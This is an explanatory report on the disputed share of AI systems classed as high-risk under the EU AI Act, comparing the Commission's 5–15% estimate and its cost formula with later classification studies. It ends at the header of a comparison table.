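# How much AI is high-risk under the EU AI Act? The Commission's estimate and the studies that dispute it

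## What is a high-risk AI system, and where did the Commission's 5% to 15% come from?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main requirements apply to one class of product, the "high-risk AI system", so the size of that class, which is disputed, largely determines how much the law costs and how many companies it affects. In 2021 the Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, classified 106 enterprise AI systems and found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear.

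### The risk classes and the two routes into high risk

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, the use for which the provider offers them. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems if their providers meet a long list of requirements. Its transparency obligations, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot and labelling deepfakes, can apply to both high-risk and other systems, so they do not define a separate class. Systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk count as low-risk or minimal-risk, and the Act places few requirements on them.

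Some AI systems are high-risk because of Annex I, a list of EU product laws on machinery, medical devices, lifts, toys and other goods. An AI system is high-risk under this rule if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent "notified body" checks the product before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. For example, software that detects tumours in scans is high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval as a medical device. AI in a product that the maker may certify alone is not high-risk under this rule.

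The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list names particular uses within each area, so a program that decides who gets into a university is high-risk but one that draws up the lecture timetable is not. Negotiators later added the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk.

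A provider of a high-risk AI system has duties before and after the sale. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), by ITIF, a US think tank critical of the law, summarizes the duties in the 2021 draft. The provider must train the system on suitable data, keep it traceable and open to human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. It must also run a quality management system, write technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the law, register it in an EU database and monitor it once it is on the market. The adopted Act keeps these core duties, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which also proposes delaying the dates on which the high-risk rules start to apply.

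### The cost formula

The Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% comes from a cost calculation in its impact assessment, SWD(2021) 84, which it published with its proposal. Its staff compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. To estimate the cost of regulating only high-risk systems, they needed to know what share of the market those systems would make up.

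They drew on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The CEPS team broke the planned requirements into tasks, estimated the minutes each would take, priced most of the labour at €32 an hour and added the cost of purchases and extra staff. The team put the total for one average system at €29,277, made up of €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy.

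Commission staff kept only part of this sum. They left out robustness and accuracy, reasoning that any competent firm already checks whether its product works, and they assigned the cost of human oversight to the companies that use a system, because those companies incur it. This left about €10,000 for the supplier. They then subtracted roughly a third for work that firms would do without any law, the "business-as-usual" factor, which left €6,000 to €7,000 of extra cost per system.

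The rest is multiplication:

*total cost = AI investment × (extra cost per system ÷ development cost per system) × high-risk share*

The staff assumed a development cost of €170,000 and put the extra cost at roughly 4% to 5% of it. (The exact figures are 3.5% to 4.1%.) Forecasts of AI investment in the EU in 2025 ranged from €30 billion to €65 billion. If the law covered all AI, the extra cost would be about €3 billion, which is 4% to 5% of the upper forecast. Taking 5% to 15% of €3 billion gives €150 million to €450 million, which appears in the impact assessment as €100 million to €500 million. The staff applied the same 5% to 15% share to the cost of outside verification, reducing it from €1–3 billion for all AI to around €100 million.

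The high-risk share rests only on an argument, while most other terms in the calculation rest on a source such as a wage statistic or a market forecast. The staff wrote that they could not give a precise cost estimate because the legislator had not yet decided the list of high-risk applications. They reasoned that because the option reserved the high-risk class for "exceptional circumstances", the share could be estimated at no more than 5% to 15%. This infers the law's effect from its intention, and the staff cited no sample of systems that anyone had classified. A page later they wrote more firmly that 5% to 15% of applications "are estimated to constitute a high risk".

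The CEPS team had used 10%, the middle of the range, and was more open about the uncertainty. The team wrote that the actual proportion "is unknown" and would depend on the definition of high risk, and that companies would change what they invest in once they knew the rules.

The Commission also stated the range as a share of applications but applied it to money. This is harmless if every high-risk system adds the same fixed compliance cost whatever its price, or if high-risk systems cost as much to build as other systems, as the CEPS team explicitly assumed. It matters if compliance costs grow with the size of a project and high-risk projects are larger. For example, if 10% of systems are high-risk and each costs twice as much as an ordinary one, they make up 18% of spending. The formula also implies a number of systems, which the impact assessment doesn't give. Dividing €65 billion by €170,000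 per system gives about 380,000 systems, of which 5% to 15% is between 19,000 and 57,000.

When the Commission announced the proposal in April 2021, it expressed the same expectation without a figure, placing the vast majority of AI systems in the minimal-risk class, with spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples. The impact assessment similarly states that the "vast majority" of small and medium-sized companies "would not be affected at all". But most small companies develop no AI, so that could be true whatever share of AI systems turned out to be high-risk.

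### The dispute over €31 billion

In July 2021, Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, published a far higher cost estimate. His report, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

Mueller had worked from the same support study, which put the full cost of €29,277 at 17% of a €170,000 system. As an intermediate step, the study projected that cost over all AI investment in the EU. Its upper projection for 2021 to 2025 totals €31.3 billion.

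Three of the CEPS researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that September in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI, although the main requirements bind only high-risk systems, and that he had ignored business-as-usual costs. In their tables, deducting business-as-usual costs lowers the five-year total from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion, and assuming that only 10% of AI is covered then lowers it to €2.4 billion. The high-risk share accounts for almost the whole gap between the two sides' estimates. The estimates of compliance costs for 2025 alone are as follows.

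| Estimate | Share of AI covered | Extra cost, as a share of a system's price | EU total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission staff, impact assessment | 5% to 15% | 4% to 5% | €100 million to €500 million |
| European Commission, support study | 10% | 11% | €347 million to €726 million |
| Mueller | 100% | 17% | €10.9 billion |

Mueller defended his figure in an exchange with a Commission official that Tech Monitor published. He called the 10% arbitrary and argued that the sectors covered by the high-risk designation make up as much as 35% of the European economy. He expected the share to rise because the draft's definitions were vague and regulators could extend the list. The official answered, correctly, that a sector's appearance in Annex III does not make every AI application in it high-risk. In education, for example, CEPS pointed out that the draft covered only systems that assess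 students or determine access. Even a 35% share would not support Mueller's headline figure, because applying it to €31.3 billion gives €11 billion, about a third of what he announced.

Mueller's complaint about the 10% assumption is stronger, and CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge the figure. Mueller said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* that the whole argument depended on how much AI the law would class as high-risk.

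The dispute over costs to individual companies was about quality management systems, the documented procedures a firm uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Mueller warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. Researchers at CEPS suspected that this figure was the sum of two estimates, up to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system and take one product through assessment, and €71,400 a year for upkeep. Those estimates are for a firm with 100 employees, whereas Mueller's small business had at most 50. For a firm of 50 with no such system, the support study puts the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000. For one that only has to upgrade its system, the cost is €159,000 to €202,000. Mueller's figure is about a quarter above the top of the range for a firm of 50 with no system.

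The Commission, by contrast, set the cost too low. Its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system includes nothing for quality management because, its staff told the outlet that quoted Mueller, most companies making AI systems already have the procedures in place. This is plausible for systems covered by Annex I, since makers of medical devices already undergo such audits. The impact assessment makes no comparable case for most Annex III providers, such as a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants, and the CEPS team warned that the upfront cost "could effectively impose an entry barrier" for smaller firms. The team's figures rest on only two interviews with one health-software specialist at Philips, whose estimates six of eleven workshop respondents judged the most realistic. Still, the order of magnitude matters, because a thousand first-time providers at €216,000 each would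 spend €216 million, more than twice the lower end of the Commission's estimate for the entire EU. The number of such providers depends on how much AI is high-risk.

Others soon repeated these figures without the assumptions behind them. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss cited both the 35% and the €400,000 when he asked fellow members of the European Parliament to commission a substitute assessment. He also asked, more usefully, whether Parliament should shorten the list of high-risk areas if the true share proved higher than the Commission had said. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, still used the €31 billion figure in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, more than four years after the CEPS reply had rebutted it.

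### The same figure in 2025

The Commission had a clear opportunity to revise its estimate in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. By then the list of high-risk uses was settled law, so the difficulty its staff had cited in 2021 no longer applied. Yet the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which sets out the expected savings, repeats the range of "5% to 15% (median 10%)" and the €100 million to €500 million total. From that total, the staff derived €68 million to €204 million of the yearly savings they expected from the AI amendments.

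The Commission's staff also used the share of applications that are high-risk as a "proxy" for the share of companies that have high-risk systems. About 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees use AI. The staff assumed that a third of these also develop it and that 10% of the developers have high-risk systems, which gives 7,425 companies. The proxy is poor because a company with several systems has several chances of having a high-risk one. If each system has a 10% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 27% of companies with three systems will have at least one.

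Elsewhere, the document contains an arithmetic error. For "small mid-caps", companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms, the staff started from 38,000 companies, of which 41% use AI, and applied the same third and 10%. That gives about 520 companies, but the document lists 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41%. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes the savings estimates for the whole package as "overly simplistic and one-sided", and the criticism is fair for these figures.

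The staff acknowledged, a few paragraphs before they reused the range, that many of the difficulties with the Act come from uncertainty about what a safety component is and how the high-risk classification works. They left both questions to guidelines that the Commission had not yet published.

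## What did appliedAI find when it classified 106 enterprise systems?

In March 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 AI systems that companies were using. The Commission's staff had cited no classified systems to support their estimate. appliedAI's reviewers classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk. They could not classify another 42 (40%), and they thought one system might be prohibited. The high-risk share was therefore between 18%, if all the unclear systems were low-risk, and 58%, if they were all high-risk.

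The Bavarian State Ministry for Digital Affairs and appliedAI published the study together, hoping to influence the negotiations. Andreas Liebl, appliedAI's managing director, wrote in a foreword that the law meant extra effort for European industry and a disadvantage in the global race for AI leadership. Judith Gerlach, the Bavarian digital minister, called some of the results alarming and wrote that there was still time for countermeasures. They mainly wanted clearer rules, and neither wanted high-risk systems to go unregulated. A large number of unclear cases supports the demand for clearer rules, so it matters how the reviewers came to classify 42 systems as unclear.

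### The library and the method

The systems came from a public library of use cases that appliedAI had built in a project funded by the German economics ministry. Each entry describes a company's situation, its business problem and the AI system it adopted. appliedAI took the examples from public sources to illustrate what AI can do, and chose them without the AI Act in mind. It calls the choice random, but this is not a random sample in the statistical sense, because nobody has a list of all AI systems in use to draw one from. Some of the users are outside the EU, such as Swisscom in Switzerland and Oakland's airport in California.

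The reviewers asked four questions about each system:

1. Is it an AI system as the draft law defines the term?
2. Does it fall within the law's scope?
3. Is it prohibited?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

appliedAI classified the systems left over at the end as low-risk. It did not consider transparency obligations in the count. It had developed the method in a working group with several partner companies, and lawyers and experts from the EU institutions commented on the study.

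The reviewers worked mainly from the Commission's draft of April 2021, but also consulted amendments proposed in Parliament in April 2022 and the position that the member states' governments reached that November. They did not keep these texts separate. The study attributes a list of sensitive uses to the Commission, but key phrases match the governments' version, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The list also includes two police uses, crime analytics and deepfake detection, that the governments had deleted. This matters because several unclear cases depend on the governments' wording, while the count mostly leaves out the exemptions that came with it.

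### Differences between business functions

The library covers ten business functions, with 8 to 14 systems in each.

| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 (one possibly prohibited) |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
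| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Production and manufacturing | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| All | 19 | 42 | 44 | 106 |

Human resources stands out because the draft named recruitment and staff evaluation as high-risk uses. For instance, the car-rental comparison site HAPPYCAR asked job applicants for a one-minute video, which Retorio's software used to produce a personality profile. Marketing is at the other extreme because the draft mentioned hardly anything that marketing departments do. One typical low-risk tool tracked social media posts about Somersby cider.

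The possibly prohibited system uses face recognition and weapon detection to screen people as they approach Oakland's airport. The draft banned live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as preventing a threat to life. The library entry had too little information for the reviewers to tell whether an exception applied.

### Why 42 systems were unclear

Thirty of the unclear cases concern Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. Thirteen of these fall under law enforcement, five under employment, five under critical infrastructure, three under justice, two under education and two under essential services. The other 12 concern the list of product laws, then called Annex II, and usually raise the question of what counts as a safety component.

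One of the more serious doubts concerns employment. Swisscom has 4,000 sales and service employees, who handle more than 50 million contacts a year, and it uses AI to send each call to an employee who performs well with that type of request. The high-risk list covered AI that allocates tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits. appliedAI was unsure whether the routing counted, because it saw the system as only recommending the next step. Elsewhere in the study, it suggested that a prompt should count as a task only if ignoring it has bad consequences for the worker. By that test, employees who must take the calls they receive are being given tasks. It is less certain whether skill with a type of call is a personal trait, but under the list's wording the system is probably high-risk.

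There is much less reason for doubt about a recipe chatbot from the food brand Maggi. Customers use WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger to tell it which ingredients they have and what they like to eat. It picks from 2,500 recipes and explains steps such as peeling a pineapple. The reviewers reasoned that these are instructions based on personal characteristics, so the chatbot might be allocating tasks. But the rule on allocating tasks falls under employment and concerns people in work-related contracts. Classification also depends on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Maggi offered its chatbot to people cooking at home. appliedAI concluded in a later chapter that private use of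 a cooking chatbot is probably not high-risk, yet it kept the system among the 42.

A railway example shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a safety component. Cameras beside the track photograph passing freight trains, and AI identifies damaged parts, sorts the damage into seven types and alerts the maintenance team. Under the proposal, a safety component had to be part of a product or system. The cameras are not part of the train, but the train could be dangerous if they miss a damaged part. appliedAI asked where the "system" ends. The same problem arises for a smartphone app that predicts when a lift needs repair.

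In the railway case, however, the answer would have made no practical difference. The European Commission had proposed that only Article 84, which requires the Commission to review the law periodically, should apply to safety components of trains, so the operator's supplier would have had none of the high-risk duties. appliedAI pointed this out but still counted the system as unclear. The exception also covers cars, so it settles another unclear case, a seat bracket that General Motors designed with AI. The reviewers treated electric cars as machinery, although the proposal lists the EU's motor-vehicle regulation among the laws to which only Article 84 applies.

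Law enforcement is the largest group, which is surprising for a sample of company software. The list covered AI used by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, and appliedAI asked whether a bank that does so is acting on behalf of the police. Its reviewers answered inconsistently:

- **ID 107, high-risk.** Danske Bank's software monitors transactions and flags suspicious ones for compliance officers. The reviewers classed it as high-risk because its purpose is to assess whether someone has committed a crime.
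- **ID 108, unclear.** A fraud-detection system used by the retailer A.S. Adventure also flags suspicious transactions for human review. The reviewers could not tell whether its user would be acting on an authority's behalf.

The question of who is acting for whom applies equally to Danske Bank, and nothing in the two descriptions justifies the different results.

A narrow reading of "on their behalf" is more plausible for both. The European Commission had defined a law enforcement authority as a public authority responsible for fighting crime, or a body that national law entrusts with public powers for that purpose. A bank has a duty to monitor payments but no such powers. A broad reading would cover almost any software that helps a company obey the law. The reviewers thought it might include Electrolux's automated check of travel expenses, and even a document search by Civil Rights Corps,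 a US non-profit building a case against a private parole system. If all 13 law-enforcement cases were low-risk, the highest possible share of high-risk systems in the sample would fall from 58% to 45%. The 45% figure is derived from appliedAI's counts and does not appear in its study.

Suppliers of cybersecurity software could not easily tell whether it was high-risk. The consultancy Aprio, for example, uses a tool that finds weaknesses in computer networks, which might be a safety component of critical infrastructure if the supplier also sold it to a power company. appliedAI asked whether the supplier could keep the tool out of the high-risk class by restricting who may use it. It also asked whether the national or the European definition of critical infrastructure applied, since under national definitions the same tool could be high-risk in one country and low-risk in another. The Council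 of the European Union had already resolved part of this by stating that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. appliedAI noted that Aprio's tool would then be low-risk, but left it in the unclear group.

Other cases were unclear because their descriptions in the library lacked detail. A pharmaceutical company, for example, manages 80,000 mobile devices with one program, and the reviewers speculated that some of the devices might be insulin pumps. appliedAI acknowledged this problem and said the unclear share might be lower with more information. The 40% therefore reflects both unclear law and incomplete descriptions, but a provider that knows its own product would face only the unclear law. appliedAI's *Trustworthy AI*, a later guide to implementing the Act, repeats the 40% as evidence of how hard companies find classification.

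### How firm is the 18%?

The 19 high-risk classifications are less secure than they look. The study describes five of them, and only HAPPYCAR's video interviews are a straightforward case. Danske Bank's software has the problem already mentioned, and the other three are also doubtful:

- **Cyberattack detection at the Energy Saving Trust.** The reviewers assumed that this organisation, which promotes energy efficiency, helps to generate and distribute electricity. They also noted that the system would not be high-risk under the governments' text.
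- **An early-warning tool for lenders.** Deloitte's software searches the internet for signs that a borrower may become insolvent. It is high-risk only if the borrowers include private individuals, and the description mostly concerns companies.
- **Voice recognition at a financial firm's call centre.** The reviewers treated this as biometric identification. But the proposal's definition of remote identification concerns finding people whose presence the user cannot predict, while the call centre merely checks that callers are who they claim to be.

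If these four systems were not classed as high-risk, the high-risk share would be 15 of 106, or 14%, which is within the Commission's range. The study does not report this recalculated share. It could be too low, because the study describes only six of the 44 low-risk systems, and some of the other 38 may be high-risk.

The choice of systems has an even larger effect. Human resources supplies 9 of the 19 high-risk systems but only 10 of the 106 in the sample. Leaving it out reduces the high-risk share to 10 of 96, or about 10%, the middle of the Commission's range. There is no good reason to leave it out altogether, since companies do use AI to hire people. But the library has roughly equal numbers of systems for each function, and companies do not necessarily use AI in those proportions. If human resources made up 5% of enterprise AI instead of 9%, and everything else stayed the same, the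 high-risk share would be about 14%. (Neither calculation is appliedAI's.)

The sample could also understate the true share, because appliedAI looked at general business functions and left out AI made for particular sectors, such as medicine, aviation, education and public administration. Several of these sectors contain many of the uses and products that the law singles out. appliedAI said that its results do not represent all AI applications, and that it could not tell whether they represent AI in European companies.

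appliedAI did not report a confidence interval, but even if its sample had been random, the 95% interval for 19 out of 106 would run from roughly 12% to 26%. That overlaps the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%, so the study could not have refuted it. appliedAI did not claim to have done so. It described 18% as slightly above the Commission's maximum and wrote that the figure fitted well with the upper end of the Commission's range.

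### What the 58% depends on

The upper figure assumes that all 42 unclear systems are high-risk. But appliedAI reported that, according to EU officials it discussed them with, most could fall into the lower-risk class. It did not name the officials or say how many systems "most" meant. If that was at least 22, then at most 39 of the 106 systems, or 37%, would be high-risk.

appliedAI nonetheless took the upper figure seriously because it expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt. Suppliers had told it that customers were already reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. This is a reasonable concern, but it is about how companies behave and not about what the law covers. Companies also have a reason to lean the other way, since a low-risk classification saves them money, and the study has no data on which choice they make more often.

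appliedAI compared which business functions would be attractive for AI investment if all the unclear systems were low-risk and if they were all high-risk. It counted a function as attractive if its high-risk share was below 50% and companies had high interest in using AI there, according to a survey by the German industry association Bitkom. Logistics, marketing, production and purchasing qualified in the first scenario, but only marketing and purchasing did in the second.

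appliedAI admitted that the 50% threshold was hypothetical, and the result is very sensitive to it. In the high-risk scenario, production exceeds the threshold with 5 of 9 systems and logistics with 6 of 11, so reclassifying one system in each would bring both back below it. One of the six in logistics is the set of railway cameras, which would have had no high-risk duties in any case. Another is a delivery schedule for gas cylinders, which the reviewers found unclear because it uses the habits of pub owners, although the rule concerns the traits of workers.

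Under the Commission's cost formula, a high-risk share of 18% would give compliance costs of about €0.5 billion, the same as the Commission's own upper estimate. Counting the unclear cases as high-risk would raise the share to 58% and the cost to about €1.7 billion. appliedAI did not do this calculation itself.

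## Do other studies find the same share?

Other counts of real products and companies put the high-risk share between 10% and 33%, compared with appliedAI's 18%. The studies differ in what they counted, who classified it and how they treated doubtful cases.

### Start-ups and government bodies that classified their own systems

The *AI Act Impact Survey* (appliedAI, 2022), published three months before the study of 106 systems, asked 113 start-ups in six EU countries which risk class their flagship product would fall into under the draft law. About 33% chose high-risk and another 15% were not sure, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. These add up to 48%, and appliedAI advertised the result as "33% - 50%". Like appliedAI's later 58%, the upper figure counts every doubtful case as high-risk.

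The 33% figure is also weak evidence. About a third of the start-ups had not looked into the Act before the survey, and appliedAI acknowledged it did not know how well respondents understood the criteria it gave them. National AI associations distributed the questionnaire, and several signed a foreword warning that Europe would lose its innovative power in AI. Start-ups that worried about the law were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the share.

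appliedAI also questioned 15 venture capital firms, 73% of which expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. That is ten or eleven firms, and 40% of the 15 had not studied the law beforehand. Their answers are a guide to investors' mood in late 2022, and have no bearing on how much AI is high-risk.

appliedAI recommended narrowing the high-risk criteria until the share came closer to the Commission's forecast of 5% to 15%. This treats that forecast as a target. If the forecast was too low, the Commission underestimated the cost of the law, which is a good reason to redo the calculation. But whether software that screens job applicants needs regulation depends on the harm it can do, not on how many companies sell it.

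Unlike start-ups answering a survey, government bodies have something to lose by calling a system high-risk, because the label brings duties. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems and estimate each one's risk class under the final Act. The report covers 287 systems in use or on trial. The organisations classed 30 of them (10%) as high-risk, 60 as limited-risk, meaning that only transparency obligations apply, and 155 as minimal-risk. They did not know the class of the other 42 (15%). If all 42 were high-risk, the share would be 25%.

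This is surprisingly low for a group that includes the police, the benefits agency and the migration authorities, whose work takes up much of Annex III. One reason is that many of the systems do office work, such as searching documents or transcribing interviews. But the auditors did not check the answers, and they warned that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk class. One organisation had provisionally put simple AI in the minimal class and advanced image and text processing in the limited class, although the law classifies systems by what they are for rather than how sophisticated they are. Three organisations put fingerprint matching in three different classes, perhaps because they use it for different purposes.

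Conversely, some of the 30 may have been wrongly counted as high-risk. One example in the report is a system that detects and responds to digital security threats. Under the governments' 2022 exception for cybersecurity components, it might not be high-risk.

### Why the unclear share fell from 40% to 4%

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023), three independent reviewers, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, each classified the same project descriptions under the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. They met after every 50 descriptions to discuss their differences. The descriptions came from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded German AI network with a public map where companies and researchers present their own projects.

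The team received 760 entries in autumn 2019. It removed 225 of them because they were duplicates, had no recognisable product or AI component, covered several systems at once, or were too vague. The reviewers could not agree on another 21. They classified the remaining 514 as follows:

- 160 (31%) were high-risk.
- 39 (8%) had transparency obligations only.
- 315 (61%) were low-risk.
- None were prohibited.

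The paper's abstract gives the share of regulated systems as about 30% and describes the rest as low-risk. This leaves out the 39 systems with transparency obligations. With them, the draft law would have regulated 199 systems, or 39%.

Medical devices account for 98 of the 160 high-risk systems. The other 62 make up 12% of the sample, and only 25 systems (5%) were high-risk because of Annex III. In appliedAI's library, by contrast, about half the high-risk systems were in human resources. The 160 also include 18 systems covered by laws on vehicles, ships and aircraft. The draft applied none of the high-risk duties to these systems, and not counting them as high-risk lowers the high-risk share to 28%.

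Hauer and colleagues concluded that there was no need to fear over-regulation, although their high-risk share, 31%, was nearly the same as the one that had alarmed appliedAI three months earlier. The two groups judged their results by different standards. Two members of Hauer's team had spoken at a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, where opponents argued that any regulation would probably go too far, and a 61% low-risk share is reassuring in light of that fear. appliedAI compared its result with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%, and by that standard Hauer's 31% is also far too high.

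The two teams differ much more on the share of unclear cases. Hauer's team could not resolve 21 of the 535 systems left after cleaning, or 4%, while appliedAI classed 40% of its systems as unclear. Much of this gap arises because Hauer's team discarded entries with thin descriptions, whereas appliedAI counted such entries as unclear. In 70 cases, Hauer's reviewers noticed that a description was too thin only when they discussed the entry.

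Discussion settled many of the remaining doubts. In 139 of the 514 classified cases, at least one reviewer had initially ticked "not sure". Adding these to the 21 unresolved cases and the 70 discarded ones gives 230 doubtful cases out of 605, or 38%, almost the same as appliedAI's figure. (This is a recalculation from the paper's numbers, and the paper does not report it.)

Which figure is more useful depends on who has to classify the system. All three reviewers initially chose the same class for 311 of the 514 systems, or 61%. The team considered this very high, since chance alone would have produced 26%. Still, in four cases out of ten, trained reviewers began with different answers or with doubts. They often needed each other's expertise, because the computer scientists struggled with references to other laws and the legal scholar struggled with the technology. A small company may have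 nobody to fill those gaps, but it knows its own product far better than reviewers who have only a one-paragraph description.

Most of the cases that remained unresolved after discussion concerned the wording of the law. Eight depended on the meaning of "safety component", a term appliedAI had also struggled with. One was a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise, and the reviewers could not tell whether noise reduction was a safety function or simply the product's purpose. Three others were programs that predict when machines need maintenance. If ordinary inspections would still catch a fault that the program missed, the program is probably not a safety component. But companies may drop those inspections as they come to trust the software, which could then become a safety component without any change to its code. Another six cases concerned the meaning of "interaction" with people, which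 affects only the transparency obligations.

The *Risk Classification Database*, published in September 2024 by appliedAI's non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, combines both samples. Of its 641 systems, almost 3 in 10 are high-risk and about 1 in 10 are unclear. These figures add no new evidence, because the two original studies already contain 179 high-risk systems (28%) and 63 unclear ones (10%) between them. The combined shares are close to Hauer's results because 535 of the 641 systems come from his team. The drop from 40% unclear to 10% therefore doesn't mean that the law had become clearer. The institute also repeated the older study's caveat that the sample excludes industry-specific AI, such as medical AI, although medical devices are the database's largest high-risk group.

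### What the 2026 start-up study counts

The largest count under the final Act, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appeared in 2026 and covers 628 German start-ups. The Bavarian digital ministry, which had co-published the study of 106 systems, paid for this one. It had four steps:

1. A language model with web search went through each company's public material and described its products as separate use cases, 2,451 in all.
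2. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each assigned every use case to a risk class. The class with the most votes won, and a tie went to the lower class.
3. Two human reviewers checked the results and could overrule the models.
4. The institute gave each start-up the class of its riskiest use case.

The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency obligations and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. With the 69 included, the high-risk share would be 23% if none of them were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

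The models alone classified 197 start-ups (35%) as high-risk. Human reviewers rejected more than a quarter of those labels, moving 49 start-ups to the low-risk class and 6 to the transparency class.

The reviewers did not move any start-up up into the high-risk class. The models may have been cautious enough to miss nothing. But the reviewers started from the models' answers, whereas Hauer's team read each case afresh, and people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them. The annex also doesn't make clear whether the reviewers checked all 2,451 use cases or only about one per company. If they checked only one per company, they would not have found any high-risk products that the models had missed among the rest.

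The reviewers did not apply the Article 6(3) filter, because the Commission had not yet published guidance on it. Applying it would probably lower the figure, because some start-ups that fall under Annex III would no longer count as high-risk.

The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% "does not apply to German AI startups". But the Commission's figure was a share of applications, and 25.4% is a share of companies. A start-up with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as a high-risk start-up. With 2,451 use cases among 628 companies, the average is about 3.9 each. If the 559 classified start-ups have that average, they have about 2,180 use cases, and the share of those that are high-risk could be anywhere in a wide range:

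| High-risk use cases per high-risk start-up | High-risk share of all use cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 2.3 | 15% |
| 3.9 (all of them) | 25% |

The Commission's upper limit would hold if high-risk start-ups had no more than 2.3 high-risk use cases each on average. That is possible but far from certain. A company that makes diagnostic software probably has several products that count as medical devices, while a company that sells general document analysis may be high-risk only because of one customer group, such as recruiters. The institute classified every use case, but its report does not break them down by risk. That breakdown would be the closest thing yet to a direct test of the Commission's figure for these companies, though the result would depend on how finely the search model had divided each company's products.

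The study is much stronger evidence against the Commission staff's 2025 assumption that 10% of AI-developing companies have high-risk systems, because both figures count companies. Applying 25.4% to the staff's estimate of about 74,250 developers gives nearly 18,900 companies with high-risk systems, instead of 7,425. German start-ups are not typical of all these developers, many of which are established firms that build tools for their own use. But if the true share is anywhere near 25%, the staff's number is far too low.

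Money is a third possible unit for measuring the high-risk share, and the one the Commission's cost formula requires. High-risk start-ups in the study had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones and €8.7 million for those with transparency obligations. If the funding data cover all three groups equally well, high-risk start-ups received about 27% of the money, almost the same as their share of companies. That share does not show how much they spent on their high-risk products, since the same funding also pays for their other products.

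### How the choice of products changes the share

Generative AI probably lowers the high-risk share. In the 2026 study, 14 of the 111 start-ups that build products on generative AI (13%) were high-risk, and 66 (59%) had transparency obligations. Of the other 448 start-ups, 128 (29%) were high-risk. Many generative products write text or answer customers' questions, which usually requires only disclosure.

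The age of a sample therefore matters. Hauer's entries date from 2019, and the reviewers placed none of them under the draft's rule on deepfakes. The appliedAI Institute for Europe took its start-ups from a 2024 list and reported that the number of German start-ups building generative AI grew by 130% over the following year, to nearly a third of the total. If the high-risk share within each group stayed the same, this shift would lower the overall figure only from 25% to about 23%.

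The share can depend heavily on which uses of AI a study includes. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) used a language model to generate 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, and the researchers classified 80 of them (58%) as high-risk. This happens to match appliedAI's upper figure, but it doesn't measure how often companies build high-risk products, because the list counts rare and common uses equally.

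The table below compares the counts. Its totals include unclear cases, so the high-risk shares from Hauer's team and the 2026 study are slightly lower here than the published ones.

| Study | What it counts | Who classified | Legal text | High-risk | Unclear |
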